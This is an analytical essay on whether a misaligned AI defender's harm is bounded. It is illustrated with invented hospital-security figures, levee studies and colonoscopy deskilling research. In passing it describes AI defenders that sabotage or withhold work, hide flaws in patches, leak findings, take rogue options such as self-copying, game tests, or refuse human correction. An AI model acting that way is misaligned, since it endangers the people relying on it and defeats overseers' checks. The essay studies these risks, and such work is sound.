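# The bounded-downside argument for defensive AI, and the harm of failed protection under reliance

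## What is the argument that a misaligned AI defender can at worst fail to protect?

An AI defender is an AI system whose assigned job is to prevent, detect or repair harm. It might find and fix flaws in software, for example, or screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone from using them to build a dangerous virus. Engineers worry about what any powerful AI system would do if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims were wrong. Defenders seem less worrying than most because protective work appears to leave little room for doing damage. The bounded-downside argument claims that a misaligned AI defender can at worst leave people as unprotected as they would be without it.

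A hospital group might use an AI to find security flaws in the software for its infusion pumps, scanners and patient records. The AI writes patches, which the hospital's engineers test and install. But the AI's aims might be wrong. Training might have left it with a habit of finishing quickly rather than thoroughly or, much worse, it might have some use for a hospital that is easy to break into. It could then skip the hard flaws, write patches that fix nothing, or withhold a discovery for a month. All of this leaves flaws unfixed, but they were there before the AI came. The AI could also try to hide a new flaw inside a patch or leak its list of flaws to a criminal, and the argument has to assume that the engineers' tests and a closed network would stop it. Under that assumption, the hospital seems to have lost only the price of the software.

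West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, describe AI alignment as a field that tries to steer AI systems toward human goals, preferences and ethical principles. A misaligned system, then, has aims or dispositions that conflict with what the people responsible for it intend, which is different from being bad at its job. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms from misdirected competence, where a system is very good at something its makers did not want, from harms caused by incompetence. People who fear an AI takeover have misdirected competence in mind. In these terms, the bounded-downside argument is that misdirected competence in a defender can do no more damage than incompetence would.

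### Why people want powerful AI on defensive work

Much of the interest in AI defenders comes from people who expect transformative AI, AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, starts from the possibility of a transition at least that large within the next few years or decades. Such AI could help attackers break into computers or design diseases, but it could also do an enormous amount of skilled work for defenders if someone directs it to that work in time.

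The best-known programme for doing so is defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in a 2023 essay called "My techno-optimism". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated its core aim, which is to build technologies that shift the balance from offence toward defence without handing more power to central authorities. The letters stand for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others. According to Big Think, the name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats speed as the overriding goal.

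Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Within a day of the new virus being sequenced, pocket air testers receive an update to recognise it, and vaccine instructions are due within weeks. At first most people do nothing and rely on air filters, which are everywhere by then. Eventually about 60 per cent of people follow a basic protocol of wearing masks and staying home, and a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid fades out in two months.

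The 2023 essay pleased people who rarely agree about AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both the investor Marc Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. The essay also attracted funding. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened a programme for defensive projects, which paid founders a stipend in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

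*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives a wider list of protective uses. Some tools would help people anticipate problems, through forecasting, fact-checking and even philosophy, and others would help rivals negotiate agreements and verify treaties. The rest address particular dangers. AI could automate AI safety research, strengthen information security to prevent the theft of powerful models, and screen for pandemic pathogens when someone tries to synthesise them or when they start to spread. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that bringing such tools forward by even months may be enough, because a protective capability could then arrive before the dangerous one it counters. A group can also build a defence on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes broad agreement.

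### The argument, premise by premise

The case for using defenders is one thing. The case for using defenders whose aims nobody has fully checked is another, and it runs like this:

1. An AI defender's job gives it no means of attack.
2. So the worst that a misaligned defender can deliver is no protection.
3. No protection returns people to the no-defender baseline, which is the loss they could expect had they never adopted the defender.
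4. So weaker alignment suffices for a defender than for a system whose work could be turned to attack.

An example with invented figures shows why the conclusion would matter. Suppose the hospital group expects to lose $10 million a year to intruders, and a patching AI that works as intended would cut this to $4 million, a saving of $6 million. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is misaligned. If a misaligned patcher can do no worse than leave the loss at $10 million, the expected saving is at least (1 − *p*) × $6 million, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1. Even at *p* = 0.5, the expected saving is at least $3 million, before the price of the software.

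Suppose the group instead had a system that was just as useful but could shut down every ward if its aims were wrong, at an added cost of $600 million. The expected result becomes (1 − *p*) × $6 million − *p* × $600 million, which is positive only while *p* stays below 6/606, or about 1 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of misalignment would be tolerable for the patcher but reckless for this system. Alignment still has value in a patcher, since half the expected saving disappears at *p* = 0.5, but people can accept more doubt about a patcher's aims before they ought to refuse it.

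The bound would also answer a common objection to accepting imperfect alignment, but only if premise 3 is true. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a tiny failure rate yields many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that failures can spread from one system to others. Suppose the patcher fails at one hospital in a thousand. Under premise 3, each of those hospitals is as safe as it was before it had the patcher, so the total never falls below the baseline, however many hospitals are affected.

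### Who holds something close to it

The four-part argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different people make separately. None of the writers discussed here makes the whole argument.

Buterin comes close to premise 1. He wants technology that keeps people safe "without assuming" that good people or good AIs are in charge, through tools that are better for building and protecting than for destroying. If a tool is poor at destruction, it matters less who holds it. But he is thinking mostly of things like air filters, vaccines and secure software, which differ from a defender with aims of its own, and he would have people build AI today as a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent. He also warns that where attack is easy, someone may pose as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently, which is much worse than failing to protect.

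Premise 1 looks right for some tools. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, discusses software that can tell whether someone has engineered a biological sequence and trace it to a region or even a laboratory. Such detection deters attackers, who must expect retribution, and he says it gives them no offensive advantage. He does not extend the claim to biodefence in general. AI that designs proteins helps vaccine makers and pathogen makers about equally, and since biology already favours the attacker, he thinks such a neutral tool leaves defenders no better off.

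Software patching fits premise 1 much less well. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post that its author admits is "not well argued for", holds that an AI able to guard against catastrophic attacks by other AIs needs broadly all of the attackers' capabilities. Hackers and security staff study the same systems and look for the same holes, but use what they find differently. The post allows an exception, because an attacker has to show that one hole exists, while a defender has to make sure that none does. A defender can sometimes rule out a whole category of flaws by proving mathematically that a program has none of them, which takes skills quite unlike hacking. Premise 1 therefore fits an AI that proves software secure better than it fits the hospital's bug-hunter.

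The overlap also worries people who favour defensive AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a warning that developing AI against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders earlier or better access to AI, lists a "deny by default" approach among its options, which there would be little reason to include if defensive skill were useless for attack. The hospital can fairly reply that its patcher may know how to attack but have no way to do it. The bound then depends on the AI's access and the checks around it rather than on the nature of the job, and premise 1 doesn't mention access or checks.

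Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, openly puts the bound at a failure to protect. In his essay "AI for AI safety", he argues for using AI labour on safety without assuming that human researchers must first make radical progress on alignment. This labour could secure the world's code, watch for rogue AI systems, block manipulation, and speed up diagnostics and vaccines. It could also help people forecast risks and negotiate limits on AI development. He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI makes AI more capable and another in which AI makes AI safer. If only the capability loop benefits from AI labour, he expects people to lose control fairly soon unless they greatly restrain development.

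Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stretch of development in which AI systems are capable enough to help enormously but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. In that case, the limits on what the AI can do in the world limit the downside, and calling its job "defensive" adds no further limit. He is not sure the sweet spot exists, because an AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over, in which case people would need substantial alignment before using it at all. He also lists "differential sabotage", the possibility that a power-seeking AI would do safety work badly on purpose. Against the spirit of premise 3, he notes that delegating to well-behaved AIs could also erode people's understanding and control.

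Wiblin and Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), came closest to debating this argument directly, on 80,000 Hours. Cotra wants people to move as much early transformative AI as possible from improving AI to protective work, such as patching critical systems before attackers find the holes. Wiblin suggested that asking a possibly misaligned AI to solve alignment is perhaps the worst application of this plan, and that it is easier to see how AI could help with other dangers. Cotra disputed this contrast, saying that an AI that wanted to keep the threat of a bioweapon in reserve would have the same incentive to do biodefence badly as to do alignment research badly.

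Later she said that if AIs deliberately withheld their help from safety and biodefence, "we're just on our own". That is very nearly premise 3, but she was describing a bad world. She also does not accept premise 1, because she thinks people must either check the AIs' work constantly, which slows everything down, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take control.

Premise 4 resembles the reasoning behind a plan described in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, which is to build an AI that is expert at AI research and have it solve alignment. The hope is that an AI with a narrower task and a smaller attack surface will be easier to make safe than general AI. The author doubts that the plan will work as stated, though he fully supports using AI to help with safety research.

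### Its appeal

Even so, the argument deserves consideration, because going without an AI defender also harms people. A hospital that waits for an AI with proven aims remains exposed to attacks through its existing security holes. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes criteria for deciding when an AI system is ready for use, treats alignment as arguably the most important of them, because a misaligned AI can become "an active liability" as well as a tool that fails. This counts against premise 2. Yet the paper also concedes that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible in open-ended settings, and that heavy constraints may make a system less effective. Requiring perfect alignment first may therefore mean that no one ever gets an AI defender.

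Cotra thinks that once AI systems automate AI research, the default course might leave only about twelve months before an uncontrollable superintelligence. Her main fear for the plan is that companies will hardly try it, and that with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people available, they might put 100 on safety. Moulange complains that scientists who design countermeasures against biological weapons may have the worst access to AI of anyone. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* argues that developers should give defence a significant share of their AI labour. A rule that let people use imperfectly aligned systems for protective work would help with all of these problems.

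The bounded-downside argument would also ease a problem in the debate over alignment itself. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 called it an "ordering error" to rely on AI for alignment work, since people need aligned AI before they can use its help safely and effectively. If the bounded-downside argument is sound, the order matters less for at least one kind of work. A hospital could take the patches that pass its tests, lose nothing when the AI fails to supply one, and leave the hard problem of the AI's aims for later.

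The reply is that people behave differently when they expect protection. The hospital lets its security staff go, connects more machines and stops keeping paper records. If the AI then fails, the hospital is worse off than one that never had a defender, so premise 3 is false.

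## What must hold for the loss to stay bounded?

Premise 3 says that a failed defender returns people to the loss they would have had without it. A small model shows when this is true and how wrong it can be. Let the yearly loss be the product of four numbers:

*yearly loss = attacks × miss rate × share of missed attacks that the fallback also lets through × exposure*

The miss rate is the share of real threats that the AI defender fails to stop or report. The fallback is the people, skills and safeguards that still work when the AI fails. Exposure is how much the hospital loses if an attack gets past both the defender and the fallback.

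Suppose intruders attack the hospital ten times a year. Before it has AI, its staff and safeguards stop eight attacks in ten, and each attack that gets through causes 1 unit of loss. With no defender the miss rate is 1, so the no-defender baseline is 10 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 2 units of loss a year.

The hospital then buys a defender that misses 2 per cent of attacks. If nothing else changed, the loss would fall to 0.04 units, and if the defender later stopped working, the loss would return to 2, as stated in premise 3. But the hospital comes to rely on the defender. It now has fewer security staff and no paper records, so the fallback fails to stop eight in ten of the attacks the defender misses. It also has more machines connected, so a successful attack causes a loss of 5 units. All these figures are invented.

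| Situation | Attacks | Miss rate | Share past the fallback | Exposure | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Defender works, no reliance | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Defender stops, no reliance | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Defender works, with reliance | 10 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Defender stops, with reliance | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 40 |

When the hospital relies on the defender, it still saves 1.2 units a year if the defender works. If the defender stops altogether, the hospital loses 40 units that year, compared with 2 if it had no defender. The extra loss of 38 units cancels the savings from about 32 good years (38 ÷ 1.2).

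A defender can do harm even if it stops most attacks. With reliance, the yearly loss is 40 times the miss rate, so it equals the baseline of 2 when the miss rate is 5 per cent. The hospital would struggle to tell a defender that misses 2 per cent of attacks, which is worth having, from one that misses 6 per cent, which is worse than none, because at ten attacks a year the first misses about one attack in five years and the second about three.

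Testing helps only if the tests resemble real attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmarks and gives the best AI score at detecting software flaws as 12.9 per cent on one and 77.8 per cent on another. Newer models will have changed both scores, but a gap that wide suggests that a miss rate depends on the test as much as on the defender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools lack standard quality-assurance methods, which makes the tools hard for critical sectors to adopt.

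Under this model, the hospital can also accept less doubt about the AI's aims than it could with the patcher in the earlier example. If *p* is the chance that the defender is misaligned and does no work all year, the expected loss is 40*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is below the baseline only while *p* is under about 3 per cent. The patcher was worth having at any *p* below 1, while a system able to shut down every ward was acceptable only below about 1 per cent. When the hospital relies on a defender, the acceptable *p* therefore falls most of the way to the stricter figure, even if the defender attacks nobody.

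### The conditions, and the premises they support

For the loss to stay near the baseline, whatever the defender's aims, five conditions matter:

- The defender cannot attack. Premise 1 claims this directly, and premise 2, that the worst it can deliver is no protection, depends on it.
- The fallback stays as good as it was before. Premise 3 needs this, because the baseline assumes the old staff and safeguards.
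- Exposure does not grow. Premise 3 needs this too, because a successful attack must cost no more than it would have without the defender.
- Attackers do not multiply or aim at the gaps. If adopting the defender attracts extra attacks, its failure leaves people below the baseline, again contrary to premise 3.
- People notice a failure soon enough to restore other protection. This supports premise 4, the claim that weaker alignment suffices, because it limits how long a bad defender can do harm.

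Not all of these conditions need to hold at once. If the fallback and exposure never change, the hospital suffers only the baseline loss when the defender fails, however long the failure goes unnoticed. Once people rely on the defender, noticing failures quickly becomes essential. This protects the hospital less than an intact fallback does, because some harm can occur before anyone reacts.

In the model, the hospital loses 39.2 units a year more while the defender is down than when it works, or about 0.11 a day, so the year's saving of 1.2 is gone after eleven days. To keep any of that saving, the hospital has to notice the failure and fix it before then, and it can't recruit and train a security team in a week. Even if it could restore the old fallback overnight, the extra machines would still be connected, and losses would run at 10 × 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 units a year until someone disconnected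 them or repaired the AI.

How soon people notice a failure depends partly on the kind of work the AI does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects AI work on cybersecurity to be easier to evaluate than the more conceptual kinds of alignment research, which would make sabotage in cybersecurity harder to hide. But he thinks reviewers need much higher standards if sabotage is possible. A manager who checks for honest mistakes, or for an employee who is trying to get a good review, may miss one who is trying to make the company fail, because a saboteur can choose flaws that will stay hidden long after the review.

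Bad work can also escape notice without any sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce badly misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, even if none of them is trying to undermine the research. Researchers might then believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe. A hospital that keeps receiving sensible-looking patches could similarly believe its systems are secure when they aren't.

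The hospital has least control over the number of attackers. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled hackers has long protected most organisations, because attackers could tailor attacks to only a few valuable targets. AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also warns that replacing human labour with AI could produce far more attacks. So far, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI is adding to the speed and scale of attacks, but nobody knows its exact effect on their frequency, partly because a rise in recorded attacks could come from better detection.

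A general rise in attacks would not by itself refute premise 3, because the baseline would rise too. If AI brought every hospital fifty attacks a year, a hospital without a defender would lose 10 units rather than 2. A hospital that relied on a failed defender would lose 200, which is still twenty times as much. More attacks weaken premise 3 when the defender itself attracts them, perhaps because the newly connected machines make the hospital a better target.

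Attackers can raise the miss rate by aiming at the defender's gaps, because the rate is an average over a mix of attacks that they choose. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI attackers to change their methods when they run into security measures. Suppose attackers discover one type of attack that the hospital's defender never catches. If they use it for only 3 in every 100 attacks, the overall miss rate rises from 2 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the defender no longer provides a net benefit. Without reliance this would matter much less, since even a miss rate of 100 per cent would only return the hospital to the baseline.

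### Whether a useful defender can lack the power to attack

Some writers doubt that the first condition can hold for any useful defender. Carlsmith counts "dangerous rogue options" among his three core objections to using AI for safety work. A rogue option is a harmful action an AI could take against its overseers' wishes, such as copying itself out of their control or manipulating people. These options make him unsure that his "sweet spot" exists. He adds that they vary by job, and that using AI militarily to enforce limits on AI development could be unusually dangerous.

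*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is more pessimistic. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, Byrnes thinks well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. The measures that might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction. A defender that does not accept correction could do far more harm than one that only fails to protect.

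The law could create a similar problem. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, points out that an AI that obeys its owners would be bound by the law, as they are, and so might not be allowed to stop a hostile AI. If it broke the law to do so, the public backlash might be so strong that the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself.

Recent models show how far attack and defence overlap in software. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders secure critical software, around Claude Mythos Preview. The company says AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting its release.

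There may be ways to separate the two. Zhuo and colleagues would confine attacking agents to closely audited test environments and use what they find to train agents that can only defend. A hospital could also keep its defender away from live systems, or use one that only proves programs secure. It isn't obvious that any of these would work for a very capable AI, but assuming that one does gives the bounded-downside argument its strongest form. Even then, the other conditions still need to hold, because the loss of 40 units in the model involves no attack by the defender.

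### A flaw-finder that replaces nobody

The conditions are easiest to meet when the AI adds to existing protection without replacing any of it. One example is CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security patches. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that human researchers were reviewing every patch before submitting it to the projects that maintain the software. The agent also uses a second AI tool to check whether the program still works as before, and tries again when a check fails.

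Suppose a software project accepts patches on these terms and its volunteers keep looking for flaws as before. The fallback is as good as it was, and users who don't know about the AI have no reason to take new risks. If the AI stops finding flaws, or starts sending worthless patches that the reviewers reject, the project is back at the baseline. Premise 3 is then very nearly true, and the project can use an AI whose aims it doesn't fully trust.

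The volunteers need to keep looking for flaws themselves. Reviewers can reject a bad patch, but they can only review patches that the AI writes. If the AI found a serious flaw and kept quiet about it, the review wouldn't reveal that. People who would search the code anyway limit the loss from that kind of failure, so a project that keeps its reviewers but stops its own searches loses part of its fallback. Reading hundreds of poor patches also takes time that the same people might have spent finding flaws.

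### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a setting much like this in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions and only need it to behave well on average over a long period. The AI may behave badly for a while, but people can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

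Christiano uses this setting to split the alignment problem into finding a good objective to train an AI on and making sure that the AI doesn't cause a catastrophe in some rare situation that its training never covered. The second part largely disappears when the stakes are low. People don't have to anticipate every tricky case, because they can train the AI on cases as they arise and each mistake does little harm.

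In the formal version, *ρ* is a limit on how much any single decision can change the expected outcome, and *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. The aim is to keep the AI's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned AI, to at most a constant times *ρk√T*. A hundred times as many decisions then allow only ten times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. But the guarantee is useful only if *ρk*, roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

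Reliance raises both *ρ* and *k*. Before the hospital relied on its defender, each missed attack caused an average loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units. Now each causes an average loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, so *ρ* is twenty times as large. The hospital has also let go the people most likely to notice a miss. If it now takes a year rather than a month to discover and correct a problem, *k* is twelve times as large, and *ρk* is 240 times as large. A deployment can therefore stop being low-stakes even if the AI stays the same.

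Keeping a powerful AI in a low-stakes setting can take a lot of work, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company using an agent to do research. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the whole datacentre. Developers keep training the agent while it is in use, which is supposed to hold its error rate below some limit.

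Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a hostile and skilful AI could make it. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand, so it should make about ten errors. The company is fairly safe if successful sabotage takes a hundred errors, but the error rate is far too high if it takes only one. The argument also requires each run to be separate from the others, since otherwise small acts of sabotage could add up. Buhl and colleagues say that it works only where unacceptable harm takes many bad actions, and that this probably won't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems.

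Defensive jobs differ widely on this test. A flaw-finder that misses a flaw leaves a hole that was already there, and someone else may find it before an attacker does. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is much harder to call low-stakes, because a single missed order could put a dangerous virus in someone's hands, and retraining the screener afterwards doesn't get the virus back. Watching a hospital network for intruders falls somewhere between the two. It might be low-stakes if an intruder could reach only one ward, but not if the intruder could reach every infusion pump.

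Defence also tends to provide little data for retraining. The hospital's working defender misses one attack every five years, so its overseers would wait a long time to learn much from real failures. They can stage attacks, which is one use for the attacking agents Zhuo and colleagues want to build. But staged attacks tend to reveal the weaknesses someone thought to look for, and an AI that recognised a test could perform well only during the test.

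Christiano acknowledges that low stakes for each decision do not guarantee a good outcome overall. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still go very badly there if people didn't understand what their AI systems were doing. Reliance can also build up in small steps, since one unfilled job or one newly connected scanner makes very little difference to the hospital's safety.

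### What the model leaves out

The model is linear in each of its four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss. Real losses often grow faster than that. A hospital that loses one ward can move its patients to another, but not if it loses every ward, and staff who can handle ten attacks spread over a year may not cope with ten in a week. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI that fails at a chosen moment, or many hospitals whose defenders fail together.

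The model also assumes that the fallback works equally well against every attack the defender misses. An attack subtle enough to get past the AI may be unusually good at getting past people too, so the fallback could be weaker than its record suggests. The model also counts only losses, which favours the sceptic. The hospital presumably connected its machines because doing so helped patients, and those benefits could justify some extra risk.

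More seriously, the model depends on good years making up for bad ones. It offsets a year of total failure with about 32 years of savings, which is reasonable for a hospital that can borrow, rebuild and carry on. But later savings can't make up for the deaths of patients whose infusion pumps stop, and a hospital that closes for good has no later years in which to save. A low average loss offers little reassurance in either case.

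The ratios between the invented numbers matter more than the numbers themselves. Reliance made the fallback let through four times as many attacks and made each one five times as damaging, which together give the factor of twenty. If reliance raised each of those numbers by only a tenth, a total failure would cause 1.21 times the baseline loss, and the defender could miss about 83 per cent of attacks before it became worse than having no defender. Premise 3 would then be close enough to true for most purposes. Whether it holds therefore depends largely on how much people actually change their behaviour when they expect protection.

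## Why can failed protection leave people worse off than no protection?

The oldest evidence on how people behave when they expect protection comes from floods. A levee is a bank that keeps a river off its floodplain, the low land it would otherwise flood. When a levee fails, the damage can be far worse than if nobody had built it, because people may have built a town behind it. This can happen even though a levee has no aims and cannot attack anyone.

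### Building behind levees

The geographer Gilbert White was an early critic of relying on levees. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) questioned how well levees and dams prevent losses if people who feel safe behind them then risk more money, and their lives, on the floodplain. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, six researchers under White later found that the United States had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the 21 years after 1936, while average yearly losses had kept rising at much the same rate. This fits White's argument but doesn't prove it, because a country that is growing richer has more to lose in each flood, and its losses might have risen even faster without the levees.

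*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) tried to isolate the effect of levees by comparing the change in house-building in places that got a new levee with the change in places that had none. New levees raised the rate of building by more than 50 per cent. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues used about seventy years of annual land maps to compare how fast urban land grew before and after thousands of levee systems were built across the mainland United States. Growth on the protected floodplains sped up by 62 per cent, against 29 per cent in the surrounding counties. The county comparison helps account for governments building levees where towns were already growing, but it can't rule out that officials chose to protect land that developers already wanted. The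 researchers acknowledge in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, their account of the project, that they measured urban growth and not the flood risk that came with it.

The effect weakened over the years and has reversed since the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws that limited building on floodplains. Better protection therefore does not have to increase exposure. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues modelled coastal areas and found that the damage from extreme floods after levee construction depends heavily on how households respond to flooding and on whether the levee breaches. The published version of that work, *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025), notes that many studies go further than White's basic point and suggest that levees raise overall risk, because they increase exposure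 by more than they reduce flooding.

### Doctors on the days without AI

Reliance can also make people less able to take over when the protection fails. The most direct evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

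Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The equipment then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

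Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, no measurable gain over the same clinics before they had any AI. The AI appears to help only if we look at the second period alone, when the rate without it was 22.4 per cent and the rate with it was about 13 per cent higher. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites an analysis of 28 such trials, with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20 per cent.

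The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI defender. Suppose a hospital turns its defender off for a week to measure its value. If the staff already rely on it, they will cope worse that week than they did before they had it, which is the correct baseline. The test would therefore overstate the defender's value.

The Polish study has serious weaknesses, many of them listed in the paper. Nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. The clinics' workload did change. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, which raised their total number of examinations, with and without AI, from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor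 of clinical AI, says that the heavier workload might explain the lower rate. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may instead have changed their habits.

The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, so their early results may have been partly luck. It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods. However, the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate.

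A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results. The Polish study used a different measure, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not between the Polish row and the others.

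| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but a moderate loss is still possible. Among the less experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been from 21 per cent lower to 34 per cent higher than at the start. Those doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which might have hidden some decline.

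Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the weakening may fade after people stop using AI. That would be only partly reassuring for people who depend on an AI defender, because if it fails suddenly, they are in the position of the Polish doctors, who had been working with AI days before. They may recover in a few months, but an attacker could strike before then.

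The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. But the possible effect is large enough to matter. If 40 per cent of the Polish patients had an adenoma (an invented figure), the doctors would have missed 29 per cent of those patients before the AI arrived and 44 per cent afterwards, an increase of about half.

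### People stop looking

If Osmani is right about habits, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them find polyps, and a study of breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Attention can lapse much faster than skill decays, and it can also recover faster if someone notices the lapse.

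The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Strauch goes through her reasoning in a later tribute with the same title, *Ironies of Automation*. People watch a screen less well after about half an hour. An alarm can alert them, but then someone has to check that the alarm works. Operators also get out of practice while the machine does the task, and Bainbridge wrote that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one." When the machine fails, the operator must step in at the worst possible moment, with little idea of what led up to it.

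Many designers hoped to prevent human error by removing the human operator. Bainbridge argued that people must still handle the cases designers failed to foresee, so an advanced system can depend more on its operators than a simple one. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed a system fault more reliably when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automatic controls.

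*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's bad instructions, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no warning. When an AI defender misses an attack, the risk is usually an error of omission. The hospital's security staff see no alert, so they don't look, although they might have spotted the intruder if they had never had the AI.

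Crashes involving driver assistance show that a person can fail as a fallback even with a steering wheel in front of them. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot and reported that he "got so comfortable" that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened within weeks. According to Kahn and colleagues, investigators found that the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel before the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Those figures don't establish whether Autopilot causes more deaths than it prevents, because they don't count the crashes it avoided.

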